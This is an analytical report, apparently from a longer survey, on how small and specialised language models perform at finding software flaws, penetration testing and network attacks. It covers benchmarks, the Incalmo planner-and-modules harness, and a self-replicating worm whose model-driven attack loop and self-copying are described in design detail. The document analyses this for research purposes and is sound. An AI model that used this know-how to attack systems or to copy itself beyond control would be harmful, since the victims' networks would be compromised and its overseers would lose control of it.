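David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, gave three models the right file for each of six flaws linked to Mythos, with three attempts per flaw. The models could read and search the code but got no hints about the flaw. GPT-5.5 found the assigned flaw in 5 of its 18 attempts, a Claude model in 1, and Kimi K2 in none. No model found the OpenBSD flaw. David and Gervais call the Claude model Opus 4.7, but the version named in their methods is the much older Opus 4.

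Kimi K2 had earned an A− for explaining the OpenBSD flaw when Fort gave it the function and a hint. With the whole file and no hint, it submitted 21 candidates, more than either of the other models, but none matched its assigned flaw. David and Gervais observed that models usually settled early on something plausible elsewhere in the file. Some of those candidates may have been real flaws, but only the assigned one counted. Kimi K2's 18 attempts cost $3.50 in total, compared with about $61 for GPT-5.5, so an equal budget would have bought Kimi K2 about 17 times as many attempts.

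The usual defence of small models is that they can be run many times. Hacktron's *Why Mythos doesn't matter for us*, from another vendor, tested repeated runs on two real flaws in a program that controls logins. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite found one flaw in nine of ten runs and the other in all ten, at about $4 a run, and beat Claude Opus 4.6, which cost $79. Hacktron suspects that it unintentionally tuned its prompts to the cheaper model. GPT-5.4 nano found the harder flaw in only one of ten runs. If that is its true rate, 20 runs would have an 88% chance of finding the flaw and would cost about $56. But each run also produced about 78 findings, so 20 runs would produce about 1,560 to check, including duplicates. Hacktron counted only detection in this test, and it found large models more accurate at checking complex flaws.

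Whether a model found the harder flaw also seemed to depend on what Hacktron's software put in the prompt. The flaw exists only when the program works alongside another server. The documentation in a successful prompt mentioned this arrangement, but a model given documentation that left it out reasonably concluded that the code was harmless.

Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) provide the best evidence for small models in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* They ran each of 24 combinations of model and agent software twice on a real program whose flaws were not public. Conventional software selected about 150 suspicious files, and the model investigated them and then reviewed its own findings. A separate review process confirmed or rejected the remaining findings. The table gives averages per run for six of the combinations.

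| Model | Confirmed security flaws | Reports that failed review | Cost per confirmed flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 121 | 15.0% | $0.87 |
| Qwen 3.8 (27 billion parameters) | 96 | 8.8% | $0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95 | 5.9% | $0.87 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.5 | 6.5% | $1.25 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.5 | 15.8% | $1.34 |
| Gemma 4 (31 billion parameters) | 21 | 20.8% | $0.01 |

Here a general-purpose model that fits on one good graphics processor equalled or beat several frontier models, with few false reports. Another small model, slightly larger, found less than a quarter as many flaws, so size alone predicts little. The best single combination found only 60% of the 265 known flaws over its two runs, which supports Fort's case for running many different models on the same code.

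Galea Curmi and Wilde also measured how much the harness contributed by comparing a minimal prompt with a detailed one that included a map of how the program's parts call one another. With the detailed prompt, Gemma's severity-weighted results improved by 86% and GPT-5.5's by only 2%. The detailed prompt may have supplied understanding that GPT-5.5 already had. Even with that prompt, Gemma found about a third as many flaws as GPT-5.5 did with the minimal one.

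### Which jobs moved to the harness

Almost all the work of splitting the task moved from the model to a person and a short program. The person decided that Fort's scanner would brief, search and question, in that order, and the program applied this plan to every file. This works because a result from one file is rarely needed to examine the next. Anthropic's designers also prescribed the main stages, but each copy of Mythos decided what to test within its file.

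The job of keeping track also moved from the model to the surrounding code, which took a surprising amount of work. GPT-5.4 nano could spot a decades-old flaw in a kernel but could not reliably give its answer in a standard format, so AISLE's engineers wrote a large amount of code to interpret its output.

The small models still carried out the individual steps, using expert knowledge supplied in the prompts. False alarms were the most common failure in detection. Later stages of the harness did part of the work of correcting them, and human reviewers and stronger models did the rest. When an attack failed at first, Mythos handled the recovery, and small models were never tested on this.

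A harness can also let a model make the decisions again, but that model must then be more capable. Niels Provos, who added the faulty code to OpenBSD in 1998, describes such a harness in APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026). A coordinating model reads a journal of everything done so far and chooses which agent works next. With Claude models and some manual steering, Provos reproduced the OpenBSD crash. After he improved the prompts and the journal, the open-weight GLM 5.1 found a previously unknown, 18-year-old flaw in another widely used program and built a test that confirmed it. GLM 5.1 ran on its developer's servers. Provos also tried a smaller model, distilled from a larger one, that might have run on a workstation, but it could not operate the workflow.

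## Small models trained for penetration testing

Penetration testing is an authorised attack on a computer system to find its weaknesses. The tester goes through the same stages as the thief at the dental firm, then writes a report instead of selling the data. Because the stages are the same, penetration testing is the most direct test of the specialist view. The small models that looked for flaws in FreeBSD, or copied themselves in Palisade's experiment, were general-purpose. Several research groups have now trained small models specifically to break into machines and compared them with the same models before training.

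Practice material is plentiful. Websites such as Hack The Box and VulnHub offer deliberately vulnerable machines, and their users publish walkthroughs of how they broke in. In "capture the flag" exercises, the attacker must retrieve a hidden piece of text called the flag.

### Worked examples, then practice

Training usually has two stages. The model first imitates worked examples, which teach it common techniques and the right form for commands. It then practises by reinforcement learning and is rewarded when a program verifies that it has succeeded. Imitation comes first because reinforcement learning can't improve a model that never earns a reward.

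Kong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Pentest-R1*, used a variant of this method on a general-purpose reasoning model with 8 billion parameters. They split more than 500 walkthroughs into about 14,000 steps, each with a command and its result, and had another language model invent a plausible thought to go before each command. In the first stage of training, the 8-billion-parameter model proposed the next step and earned most of its reward for matching the expert's command. In the second, it ran commands in real capture-the-flag exercises. It gained 1 point for finding the flag and 0.1 for each command that worked, and lost 0.1 for each that failed.

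Kong and colleagues tested the model on AutoPenBench, which has 33 penetration-testing tasks, and on Cybench, which has 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions. They counted a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded.

| Training | AutoPenBench tasks solved | AutoPenBench subtasks completed | Cybench tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 (3.0%) | 29.7% | 3 (7.5%) |
| Ordinary imitation only | 1 (3.0%) | 23.7% | 3 (7.5%) |
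| First stage only | 3 (9.1%) | 33.8% | 5 (12.5%) |
| Second stage only | 3 (9.1%) | 30.0% | 4 (10.0%) |
| Both stages | 8 (24.2%) | 33.4% | 6 (15.0%) |

After both stages, the model solved eight AutoPenBench tasks instead of three, but it completed no more subtasks than after the first stage alone. It seems to have become better at finishing tasks, not at the individual steps. This is some evidence that narrow training can teach a model to combine steps, although the subtasks follow one route and a model that took another would get no credit for them. Kong and colleagues say the practice stage taught the model to correct its own errors, but they did not measure this separately.

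On AutoPenBench, the trained model solved one task more than OpenAI's GPT-4o and one fewer than Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### Bigger gains and older rivals

In *xOffense*, Phung, Le and colleagues (2025) reported a much higher score on the same benchmark. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on write-ups of more than 1,000 practice machines and on other security material. With 32 billion parameters, it is larger than most models that Belcak and colleagues would call small. The fine-tuned model solved 24 of the 33 tasks, compared with 10 for Qwen3-32B without the extra training and 7 for GPT-4o.

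The harness divided each attack into reconnaissance, scanning and exploitation, and passed a summary from each phase to the next. When a task failed, the harness retrieved similar past cases and prompted the model to revise the plan while keeping the finished tasks. The model therefore produced the new plan, but programmers had already decided when the system should replan.

Other specialists appear in *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which covers 81 papers. Two of these specialists matter most here. *Pen-Strategist* (Ginige, Marasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to plan attacks. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (Normann, Happe and colleagues, 2026) describes PrivEsc-LLM, a model trained to gain full control of a Linux machine from an ordinary user's account.

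| Specialist | Parameters | Test | Result | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cipher | 7 billion | Reasoning about penetration tests | Beat the comparison model | Llama 3 70B |
| Pentest-R1 | 8 billion | AutoPenBench | 24.2% | GPT-4o: 21.2% |
| xOffense | 32 billion | AutoPenBench | 72.7% | GPT-4o: 21.2% |
| A Qwen3 model trained on 6,188 competition write-ups | 32 billion | Three capture-the-flag benchmarks | 13.1 points above the untrained model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: about equal |
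| Pen-Strategist | 14 billion | Similarity to reference strategies, out of 1 | 0.73 | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 0.65 |
| PrivEsc-LLM | 4 billion | Taking full control in 12 Linux scenarios | 93.3% | Claude Opus 4.7: 100% |

Llama 3 70B, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all date from 2024, and newer models have since surpassed them. Beating them shows that training can make up for a large difference in size, but not that a specialist can keep up with a current frontier model. Claude Opus 4.7, the only comparison model in the table from 2026, did better than the specialist. That may not matter to an attacker if the specialist is good enough for the intended targets.

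The percentages are also hard to compare. According to He and colleagues, results from different benchmarks can't be used to compare capability directly. Their example is PentestAgent, which solved 74.2% of the tasks on its own benchmark but 21% on AutoPenBench. Even results on the same benchmark can differ for reasons unrelated to the model. Qwen3-32B without special training solved 10 AutoPenBench tasks in the xOffense study and at most 4 in the Pentest-R1 study, which used a different harness. The gap between the two specialists, which solved 24 and 8 tasks, is therefore weak evidence about which training worked better.

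The survey also covers Perses, which comes closer to an assembly of small models. It gives small models separate roles, such as planning, writing commands and summarising. It took full control in 87.5% of its tests on FreeBSD without any frontier model. But Phung and colleagues point out that these tests used a limited, largely handmade set of weaknesses and did not cover a whole attack.

### Planning as a narrow skill

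The narrowness claim looks weakest for planning. On one benchmark in the survey, models averaged 0.41 across six stages of an attack but only about 0.25 at deciding what to attack next. Some systems delegate execution to expert modules and leave planning to a general-purpose model, but Ginige and colleagues made the planner itself a specialist.

The model, a fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, reads a summary of everything found so far, along with the last step and its result, then writes and explains the next strategy. The training data came from 240 practice machines. For 40 of them, people followed published write-ups and recorded the reasoning behind each step. Anthropic's Claude Code converted the write-ups of the other 200 into the same format. During training, the model wrote four strategies for each situation. GPT-4o scored them on whether they shared the reference strategy's reasoning, evidence,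 final decision and tools, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely.

On 40 machines kept out of training, the specialist's average similarity to the reference plan rose from 0.39 to 0.73, compared with 0.62 for GPT-5. But the test used the same four criteria as the training reward, so the specialist had been trained for this grading and the commercial models had not. A workable plan that differed from the reference would also score badly.

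A more basic problem is that write-ups describe attacks that succeeded. Someone writing up the theft from the dental firm would go straight from the empty server to the supplier's invoice, because by then he would know where the records were. Each test question also starts from a point on the successful route, so the model never has to deal with the results of its own bad plan. A high score shows that the model can predict an expert's next step when the attack is going well. That ability is useful, but the score is weak evidence that the model can plan when the situation changes.

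Ginige and colleagues also ran a better test, in which the model had to respond to the results of its own earlier plans. They replaced GPT-5 with their model as the planner in three existing harnesses and had the systems attack six machines that were not in the training data. The systems completed between 43% and 53% more subtasks than they had with GPT-5.

They also trained a second, much narrower specialist, a small classifier built on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. It reads the strategy, then picks the next kind of step from a list of nine and the tools from a list of eleven. It picked the right step 83% of the time, compared with 65% for the best general-purpose model in the test. This is good evidence that some parts of an attack need very little general ability, although the classifier chooses from a fixed list that a person wrote.

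On three of the machines, Ginige and colleagues added the specialists to one harness in turn and counted the causes of failure:

| | Original harness | With the planner | With both specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of subtasks completed | 49% | 60% | 66% |
| Failures from a wrong strategy | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Failures from unavailable or unsuitable tools | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Failures to build a working attack | 2 | 1 | 3 |
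| Other failures | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Every column has nine failures in total. The specialists got the attacks further, but the attacks then failed for other reasons. Doing one job better exposed weaknesses in the others, as one would expect if an attack needs all of them.

Planning also seems to depend on general ability that this training does not supply. The same training raised an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 0.16 to 0.33, still below the 14-billion-parameter model's score before any training. Ginige and colleagues attribute their planner's remaining strategy errors to its limited size and too little training data.

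Twelve security professionals each ranked three models' plans for five situations. They put the specialist's plan first slightly more often than Claude Sonnet 4.6's, by 3.4 percentage points, or about two of the 60 rankings. Like GPT-4o, they judged only the written plans.

### Small models without this training

*Tiny Enough to Break In* (You, Adavelly and colleagues, August 2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter model by giving it real tools and a practice machine to attack. The model had some tuning for cybersecurity but none for this task. Across three runs, it got in through 6 of the 55 network services it tried (10.9%). The six successes were the same two services in each run, and for both, the scan results pointed to one obvious action. The harness had already ranked the services by how promising they looked, and the researchers acknowledge that a simple program working down that ranking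 might have done as well.

The model issued commands that did not exist, chose tools that did not suit the service, started programs that waited for a person to type something, and treated signs of failure as progress. It was especially poor at recovering from failed approaches, and often repeated them in different words after the harness reported the failure.

In *Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents*, Probst, Happe and Cito (2026) found similar faults and tried to fix them by changing the harness. Their test had 12 scenarios in which the attacker starts with an ordinary account and must gain full control of the machine. Two general-purpose models with 7 and 8 billion parameters each solved one scenario. The researchers then supplied a checklist and reference material, made the models analyse each result before acting, and added one hint per scenario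 about where to look. Each model then solved eight scenarios, as many as GPT-4o solved with only the hints. Without the hints, the other measures helped the small models only a little, so finding the weakness was still the main difficulty.

WhiteRabbitNeo, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on cybersecurity topics, also solved only one scenario unaided, so training a model on security material does not necessarily make it a competent attacker. With all the help provided, it solved five, although frequent timeouts limited its performance.

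### Targets unlike the training data

Normann and colleagues used the same 12 scenarios but replaced the hints with training. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 2,000 successful attacks by DeepSeek V4 Flash, a more capable open-weight model. The small model then practised on newly generated machines, with a reward for taking full control and a bonus for doing it quickly. They ran each scenario ten times, with up to 20 rounds per run. A round is one call to the model plus the commands it issues.

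Success rose from 40.8% before training to 79.2% after imitation and 93.3% after practice. Imitation helped far more here than in the Pentest-R1 study, possibly because the examples were better. They came from DeepSeek, which had solved the machines in the same harness with only the information the small model would later have, whereas Kong and colleagues had to reconstruct the experts' thoughts.

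The harness stayed the same throughout, so the training accounts for the improvement. Claude Opus 4.7 cost about 83 times as much per success as the specialist. With only five rounds, the specialist solved 78.3% of runs and Opus solved 66.7%, which suggests that the specialist had learned where to look first. With 20 rounds, Opus solved every run.

To keep the test unfamiliar, Normann and colleagues removed the benchmark's passwords, file locations and vulnerable programs from the training machines. Ten of the 12 scenarios involved kinds of weakness that also appeared in training, but in different instances. The eleventh had no direct counterpart in training, though it resembled one of the trained kinds and was easy enough that WhiteRabbitNeo had solved it unaided. The twelfth involved misuse of the software that runs containers (isolated environments for programs), a kind of weakness that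 the researchers deliberately left out of training entirely.

The specialist succeeded in 112 of 120 runs. All eight failures came in the container scenario, which tested a kind of weakness it had never practised. It solved two of the ten runs there, while Opus solved all ten. This is the best evidence in these studies on unfamiliar targets, and it supports both sides of the debate. A model with 4 billion parameters can learn a kind of attack well enough to use it on machines it has never seen, but most of that skill did not carry over to a new kind. Only one kind was withheld, though, and another might have been easier.

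The other studies did not withhold a kind of weakness, so they cannot separate new instances from new kinds:

- **Pentest-R1:** Kong and colleagues tested on different benchmarks from the exercises used for practice, but did not sort the tasks by how closely they resembled the training data.
- **xOffense:** Phung and colleagues say that their training data did not overlap with the benchmarks. The specialist solved 18 of AutoPenBench's 22 teaching exercises but only 6 of the 11 tasks based on real flaws. Those flaws are public and some are famous, so write-ups of other machines may have covered them. The researchers warn that some kinds of attack dominate their data, which may limit how well the model generalises.
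- **Pen-Strategist:** Besides the unseen machines, Ginige and colleagues tried 20 capture-the-flag challenges, five times each. The specialist solved 17 of the 100 attempts, GPT-5 solved 13 and the untrained model 5. Some of the skill evidently carried over to a different type of exercise, although the specialist still failed most of the time.

Agents may have memorised the answers even to tests that look new. A survey by He and colleagues describes a study that compared a fixed benchmark with live competitions and found 71 cases in which agents had recalled a flag from their training data. Removing those cases lowered the average success rate by 29%. The survey also cites a benchmark that put firewalls in front of web applications. Every agent scored zero on the tasks that required getting past a firewall.

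A developer could fix the container failure by adding that kind of weakness to the next round of training, which is how the specialist view expects progress to happen. That works for weaknesses somebody has catalogued. The dental firm's empty server is a different problem, because nothing is misconfigured and the attacker's plan is out of date. Developers could build practice networks where files move and defenders react, and reward models for adapting, but none of these four specialists was trained or tested on such a network.

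## Network attacks with execution delegated to expert modules

The specialists in the last section learned to carry out attack steps themselves. A team from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic instead gave most of that work to conventional programs. In Incalmo, their system for authorised attacks on networks of many machines, a language model decides what to do next and the programs do it. This is the strongest experimental case for decomposition so far, because a model that almost always failed on its own almost always succeeded when it used Incalmo.

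### Leading models at the command line

In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) first tested whether leading models could attack such networks by issuing commands directly. One of their ten test networks copies that of Equifax, a US credit-reporting company that hackers broke into in 2017. The hackers exploited a publicly known flaw in two web servers, found unprotected passwords on one of them, and used those to copy personal data from 48 databases.

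The researchers tried four harnesses with models including Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The best combination was Sonnet 4 with a prompt that a security expert helped write. It copied data from one Equifax database and some of the data in a network where each machine holds the password to another. Gemini got part of the way through that second network, and the other combinations got nothing. A conventional attack program with over 1,000 ready-made actions and no language model also failed, and it often attacked the machine it was running on.

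Singer and colleagues then compared the logs with worked solutions, most closely for the two networks where the models had got furthest. Depending on the model and the network, 47–90% of commands were irrelevant to the solution. When a model attempted something relevant, it used the wrong commands 6–41% of the time, and a model that fails to break into one machine can't see the machines behind it. Sonnet 4 also tended to repeat the original break-in whenever it needed to run a command on a captured machine, instead of setting up a lasting connection. Repeating the break-in became less reliable with each machine further into the network. The model's working memory also filled up with output, including more than 30,000 characters of file names from a single command.

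Much of the waste came from choosing the wrong actions. Better specialists for each step would not have fixed this, since even a perfect password-guesser is no use on a machine that doesn't help the attacker get further into the network.

### Five tasks

Incalmo gives the model a list of five tasks. The model, which Singer and colleagues call the planner, writes short programs that combine them. A program might request a list of the networks visible from outside and then a scan of each.

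| Task the planner can order | What the module does |
|---|---|
| Scan a network | Finds machines and services with known flaws |
| Move to another machine | Looks up a way in, runs a matching attack from a library and installs a lasting connection |
| Gain higher privileges | Runs a matching attack from a library |
| Find information | Searches common locations for valuable data and passwords |
| Copy data out | Finds the shortest route back to the attacker and sends the data along it |

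The researchers call these modules "agents", but in the main experiments all five are ordinary code. Three supporting services are also ordinary code: a database that records every machine, flaw and password found so far, a search program that lists possible routes to a target, and a control server that maintains the connections to captured machines. The planner can query the database and the route search, so it doesn't have to keep everything in its working memory.

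Ordinary code therefore carried out the steps and did most of the record-keeping. The designers chose the kinds of task that make up an attack, and the planner put them in order. The planner was also mostly responsible for recovery. On the Equifax network, Sonnet 4 first took over a web server that didn't help, then recovered by trying the other one, where it found the passwords. This recovery was easy because there were only two web servers to try.

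Incalmo's only model is its planner, and every planner in the study was a general-purpose model with no special training for hacking. Its narrow parts are not models, so Incalmo is almost the reverse of what the specialist view proposes.

### The 40 networks

The full benchmark has 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines. Each system got five attempts per network, of up to 75 minutes each. It succeeded on a network if any attempt reached a critical asset, which is a database or machine that the researchers had marked as a goal. Incalmo succeeded on 37 networks with Sonnet 4 as planner, while Sonnet 4 at the command line succeeded on three. Incalmo's successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15 in model fees.

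Incalmo succeeded in all five attempts on 28 networks, and the command-line system did so on none, so Incalmo's advantage also holds under a stricter standard than one success in five. But it captured every critical asset in only nine networks, and at least half of the critical assets in 21. Sometimes the planner stopped after capturing the first asset. In many attempts, it never queried the route search for further targets, although the search could have listed them.

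This suggests a control experiment in which a short program uses Incalmo's modules to scan everything, request every route and try each in turn, without stopping after one database. Singer and colleagues report no such run. The conventional attack program comes closest, but it used its own actions rather than Incalmo's modules. If a simple loop did as well as Sonnet 4, the joining claim would hold for these networks in its strongest form. If the loop failed, its failure would show what the language model contributes.

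### Removing parts of the design

The researchers did test the system with other parts removed, but because of the cost, they ran those tests on only the original ten networks, or on three of them.

| Planner | What it had to work with | Networks | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten models, tested separately | Full Incalmo | 10 | 6 to 9 each |
| Various models | The five tasks, without access to the database or route search | 10 | 1 to 5 fewer than with full Incalmo |
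| Ten models, tested separately | The database and route search, with 19 low-level actions instead of the five tasks | 10 | 0 |
| Sonnet 3.5 | Full Incalmo, but with Sonnet 3.5 running all five modules | 3 | 0 |
| Sonnet 3.5 | Full Incalmo, but with Sonnet 3.5 running the module that moves between machines | 3 | 3 |

The most informative result is that none of the ten models reached a critical asset in any network when given 19 low-level actions, whereas Sonnet 4 with a free command line had reached at least one in two of the same ten networks. The actions mirrored the ones the modules use, so the models no longer had to get the commands right, and they could still consult the database and the route search. The remaining difficulty was combining the actions. The five tasks evidently require a lot of this, since moving to another machine means choosing a route, matching an attack to a flaw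 and securing the connection afterwards. Ordinary code can do this much combining, at least within a familiar kind of step.

The experiment with model-run modules is a closer test of the specialist view, but the results were poor. Sonnet 3.5 could replace some modules one at a time, but not all five at once. Compounding errors could explain this, but the researchers also limited each model-run module to ten interactions per task, which may have been too few. Sonnet 3.5 also had no special training for any of these jobs. A model trained to gain full control of Linux machines might do much better in the module for gaining higher privileges, but Singer and colleagues did not test any trained specialists.

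### Abstraction or model size?

Singer and colleagues conclude that Incalmo's abstractions matter more than the size of the model. In the Equifax network, Anthropic's small Haiku 3.5 copied data from all the databases when it planned for Incalmo, while the larger Sonnet 4 at the command line got into one. Between them, small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google reached critical assets in nine of the ten networks with Incalmo, compared with two for larger models at the command line.

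The conclusion is right for the models in this comparison, because changing the harness mattered far more than changing the model. But the harness seems to help only models above some minimum level of ability. The researchers also tried open-weight models and got meaningful results only from closed ones, so an attacker in 2025 who wanted a planner that no developer could switch off would have had trouble finding one. Open-weight models have improved a great deal since. Haiku 3.5 was also a less competent planner. In one attempt it took over the same 15 web servers twice and lost 35 minutes, although it could have checked the database for the machines it already held.

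A sufficiently capable model can also succeed without the modules, at least on some networks. Anthropic compared three attacks on the Equifax network. Sonnet 3.5 with a command line searched its own machine, concluded that the environment was too restricted and stopped before finding the target. With Incalmo, the same model copied data from all 48 databases. The newer Sonnet 4.5 needed only the command line. It identified the web servers' software, recalled the flaw in it and wrote the attack itself, though it succeeded in only two of five attempts.

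Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports some success without the expert modules on four of the nine Incalmo networks tested, and none on the other five. Anthropic called the five failures a critical gap but expected specialised harnesses to become less necessary as models improve. According to Anthropic, by February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had solved all five challenges in a different set of network tests with standard tools, where a challenge counts as solved if at least one of 30 attempts succeeds.

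*Cochise* (Happe and Cito, 2026) asks whether such harnesses are only a temporary remedy for weak models. Happe and Cito's own harness has 630 lines of code, compared with about 4,900 in Incalmo's core, and leaves both planning and execution to a language model. They tested it on a public practice network of Windows machines, which the survey *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026) considers closer to a real company's network than single-machine or container-based tests. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash each took over all three of the network's domains (groups of centrally managed machines) in three of five runs. Happe and Cito still expect abstraction to help smaller models, but one of the two works they cite for this is the Incalmo paper.

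A small specialist model without Incalmo's modules did very poorly. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, ran two models on eight networks from Incalmo's benchmark platform, with 2 to 30 machines each. Opus 4.6 captured 67 of the 164 hidden flags within an hour per network. The specialist, a smaller security model called alias2-mini that organisations can run on their own hardware, captured none. Nobody in either study gave a specialist Incalmo's five tasks, so a small specialist might plan as well with them as Haiku 3.5 did. Still, these results suggest that Haiku's success owed much to the modules.

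### What the designers already knew

The modules contain a lot of expert knowledge. Singer, quoted in Security Boulevard's *And Now, LLMs Don’t Need Human Intervention to Plan and Execute Large* (2025), said the team had given the model an abstracted "mental model" of how such attacks work. The designers took the five tasks from standard descriptions of an attack's stages, so the planner never had to work out that an intruder should look for passwords before trying to get into the databases. Because the planner could order only these five kinds of task, it also had far fewer opportunities to waste time.

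The same people also built the benchmark. In a summary of an earlier version with ten networks, Anthropic acknowledges that the team made some of the tools for these scenarios, and that threatening real networks would require new tools. The comparison with the command line is therefore less fair than it looks, because one system had a library of attacks suited to the flaws in the test networks. The result still has some value, because a criminal can also study common flaws and prepare for them, and many real victims, like the dental firm, have left known flaws unfixed.

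Many of the 40 networks are similar to each other. A program generated 30 of them from one recipe, which creates two to four subnetworks with 7 to 15 machines each, connects them at random, and places known flaws or exposed passwords along a path to each goal. The other ten come from about six basic designs, because four are variations on others in the set. For example, one pair differs only in whether the attacker needs higher privileges to read the data. The layouts were new to the planner, but the kinds of attack step were not. *RangeFactory* (2026), a later benchmark, places each of 287 distinct chains of attack steps in four different networks. Its larger networks made agents explore much more but only moderately affected whether they succeeded, so changing the layout around the same kinds of flaw may not make a very different test.

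### When the list of tasks is not enough

On the three networks where Incalmo never succeeded, the attacker had to scan once from outside and again from a captured machine inside, which would reveal other vulnerable servers. Incalmo had a task for scanning, and the planner could choose which machine to scan from, but it did not seem to take into account that scans from different places could give different results. Singer and colleagues propose extending the route search to account for the barriers between subnetworks. That would probably work, and the code would then supply one more piece of knowledge that the model would otherwise need.

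At the dental firm, the planner might instead be limited by the tasks it can order. A general-purpose model could well guess that a supplier has the missing records, but Incalmo has no task for reading the invoice that would name the supplier. The planner can order a search for information, but that search covers common locations for valuable data and passwords, so it would miss an invoice stored elsewhere.

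Singer and colleagues published the code partly so that other developers could add tasks. They also suggest using model-run modules where the existing ones fall short, such as for flaws that nobody has reported yet. A module with unrestricted access to a command line could serve as a fallback for almost any task, including those involving invoices. But it would need the broad ability that the fixed list of tasks was supposed to replace.

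Defenders create more of these situations, and none of the 40 networks had defenders. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues added defending agents to two networks from the same platform. Opus 4.6 had captured 6 of 6 flags on one network and 20 of 30 on the other, but it captured none when the defenders could secure every machine. This result overstates how well a real company could defend itself, because the defenders made every server on the larger network unreachable, which would also have stopped the company's own work.

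In a separate simulation of a company's network, the defender changed the passwords but left the factory login working on the monitoring system. That system had recorded the commands that changed the passwords. Opus 4.6, attacking without tactical guidance, found a new administrator password in those records and took over the network, although it needed 12 hours instead of 4. None of Incalmo's five tasks is designed to read a defender's monitoring records.

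## A computer worm that reasons with a model on one graphics processor

Incalmo's planners were closed models, so their developers could have cut off an attacker who misused them. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (June 2026), researchers at the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, the University of Cambridge and the software company ServiceNow describe a prototype worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. The worm used an open-weight model that fits on one graphics processor to choose its attacks, so no developer could have cut off access to the model. The researchers released the worm on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines.

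Earlier worms carried prewritten attacks. WannaCry, which disrupted Britain's health service in 2017, relied on a single flaw and could not spread to machines with the patch installed. The Toronto worm instead examined each machine for a weakness and put together an attack on the spot, so patching one flaw would close only one of its routes.

The researchers withheld the model's name, most of the worm's tools and parts of its harness. They disclosed that the model dates from 2025, that they did not fine-tune it, and that it needs a processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. Such processors are common in data centres and high-end workstations but not in ordinary laptops. At four bits per parameter, 80 gigabytes can hold more than 100 billion parameters, so the model may be much larger than the ones Belcak and colleagues call small. For an attacker, it matters more that the model is free and that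 nobody can switch it off.

### Five calls to the same model

The worm works in eight phases. It surveys the network, examines one machine, gets in, looks for a way to gain full control, gains it, and installs a copy of itself in three further phases. Each phase has a limited number of steps. If the worm runs out of steps before getting in or gaining full control, it goes back and picks another target.

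Each step within a phase takes several separate calls to the model. The paper describes five kinds and withholds the rest:

1. Planning: the model writes a strategy for the current target from what the worm has found so far.
2. Judging: the model compares that plan with the commands already tried and removes approaches that have failed. It doesn't see the raw output of those commands.
3. Acting: the model picks one tool and fills in the details. Only this call affects anything outside the worm.
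4. Summarising: the model reduces the result to a few facts worth keeping.
5. Checking progress: the model decides whether the attack is getting anywhere. After several negative answers in a row, the harness moves on to another suspected flaw.

The same general-purpose model answers all five, with different instructions and a different selection of facts each time. The roles are narrow, but the model is not, as in the million-step puzzle. The researchers explain that a single prompt with free use of the tools fails quickly, because command output fills the model's working memory and it loses track of the goal. They designed the harness around this and other known weaknesses of small models:

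| Weakness | What the harness does about it |
|---|---|
| Acts out of order, for example by trying to gain full control of a machine before getting into it | Offers only the tools for the current phase, and checks that the phase has succeeded before starting the next |
| Repeats attacks that have already failed | Makes the judging call, counts failures and forces a change of approach |
| Loses a password found many steps earlier | Stores confirmed facts outside the model and puts the relevant ones in each prompt |
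| Misreads long or messy output | Translates common results into short messages |
| Writes faulty commands and confuses its connections to different machines | Supplies ready-made tools for routine work |
| Does not know a technique | Adds guidance and published descriptions of flaws when they become relevant |

Ordinary code also coordinated the copies. A copy reserved a machine before attacking it so that other copies would not duplicate the work, and the copies shared any passwords they found. Copies on weak devices such as cameras could not run the model, so they sent their prompts to machines that could. A camera therefore extends the worm's reach but does none of the reasoning, although the security professor Tom Vazdar said in Live Science's *'You can't patch your way out of it'* that it becomes "a thinking node" in the attack.

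### Fifteen runs of seven days

The researchers ran the worm 15 times for seven days each. Every run began with one agent that had no information about the network's layout or flaws. On average, the worm identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, took full control of 23.1 hosts and placed working copies on 20.4. The copies reached 5.1 generations on average, not counting the starting agent, and the longest chains reached seven. The worm took about five days to reach half the network.

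The paper also states that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network. That figure matches 23.1 of the 31.3 identified vulnerabilities, while 23.1 of 33 hosts is 70%. The Hacker News (2026) describes the result as roughly three-quarters of the hosts that the worm actively targeted, which fits a denominator of 31.3. The paper's figure for copies, 61.8%, is a share of all 33 hosts.

The count of identified vulnerabilities is generous because a separate language model checked whether the right flaw appeared in the worm's list of suspected flaws, and wrong guesses on the list did not count against it. Some attacks failed because the worm had listed the right flaw but pursued another. The number of hosts taken over is more reliable because the researchers also inspected the machines directly instead of relying on the worm's logs.

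The worm is supposed to sustain itself by running its model on captured processors, but the main experiment did not test this. To run many trials at once, the researchers served every copy from a shared pool of 30 graphics processors. They separately tested whether the worm could install the model on five kinds of host, starting with an administrator's login. It succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts, compared with 30 when the installed copy relied on a model elsewhere. The researchers therefore showed that the worm can spread and that it can set up its own model, but they did not show it spreading for a week on captured processors alone. Air and colleagues reported a shorter chain in which the copies brought their model with them.

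### Trying again instead of understanding

Clark, in *Import AI 467*, a newsletter on AI research, multiplied the success rates of the three stages of an attempt. The worm found the flaw about 80% of the time, gained full control in about 53% of the cases where it had found the flaw, and installed a copy in 88% of the cases where it had gained control:

0.80 × 0.53 × 0.88 ≈ 0.37

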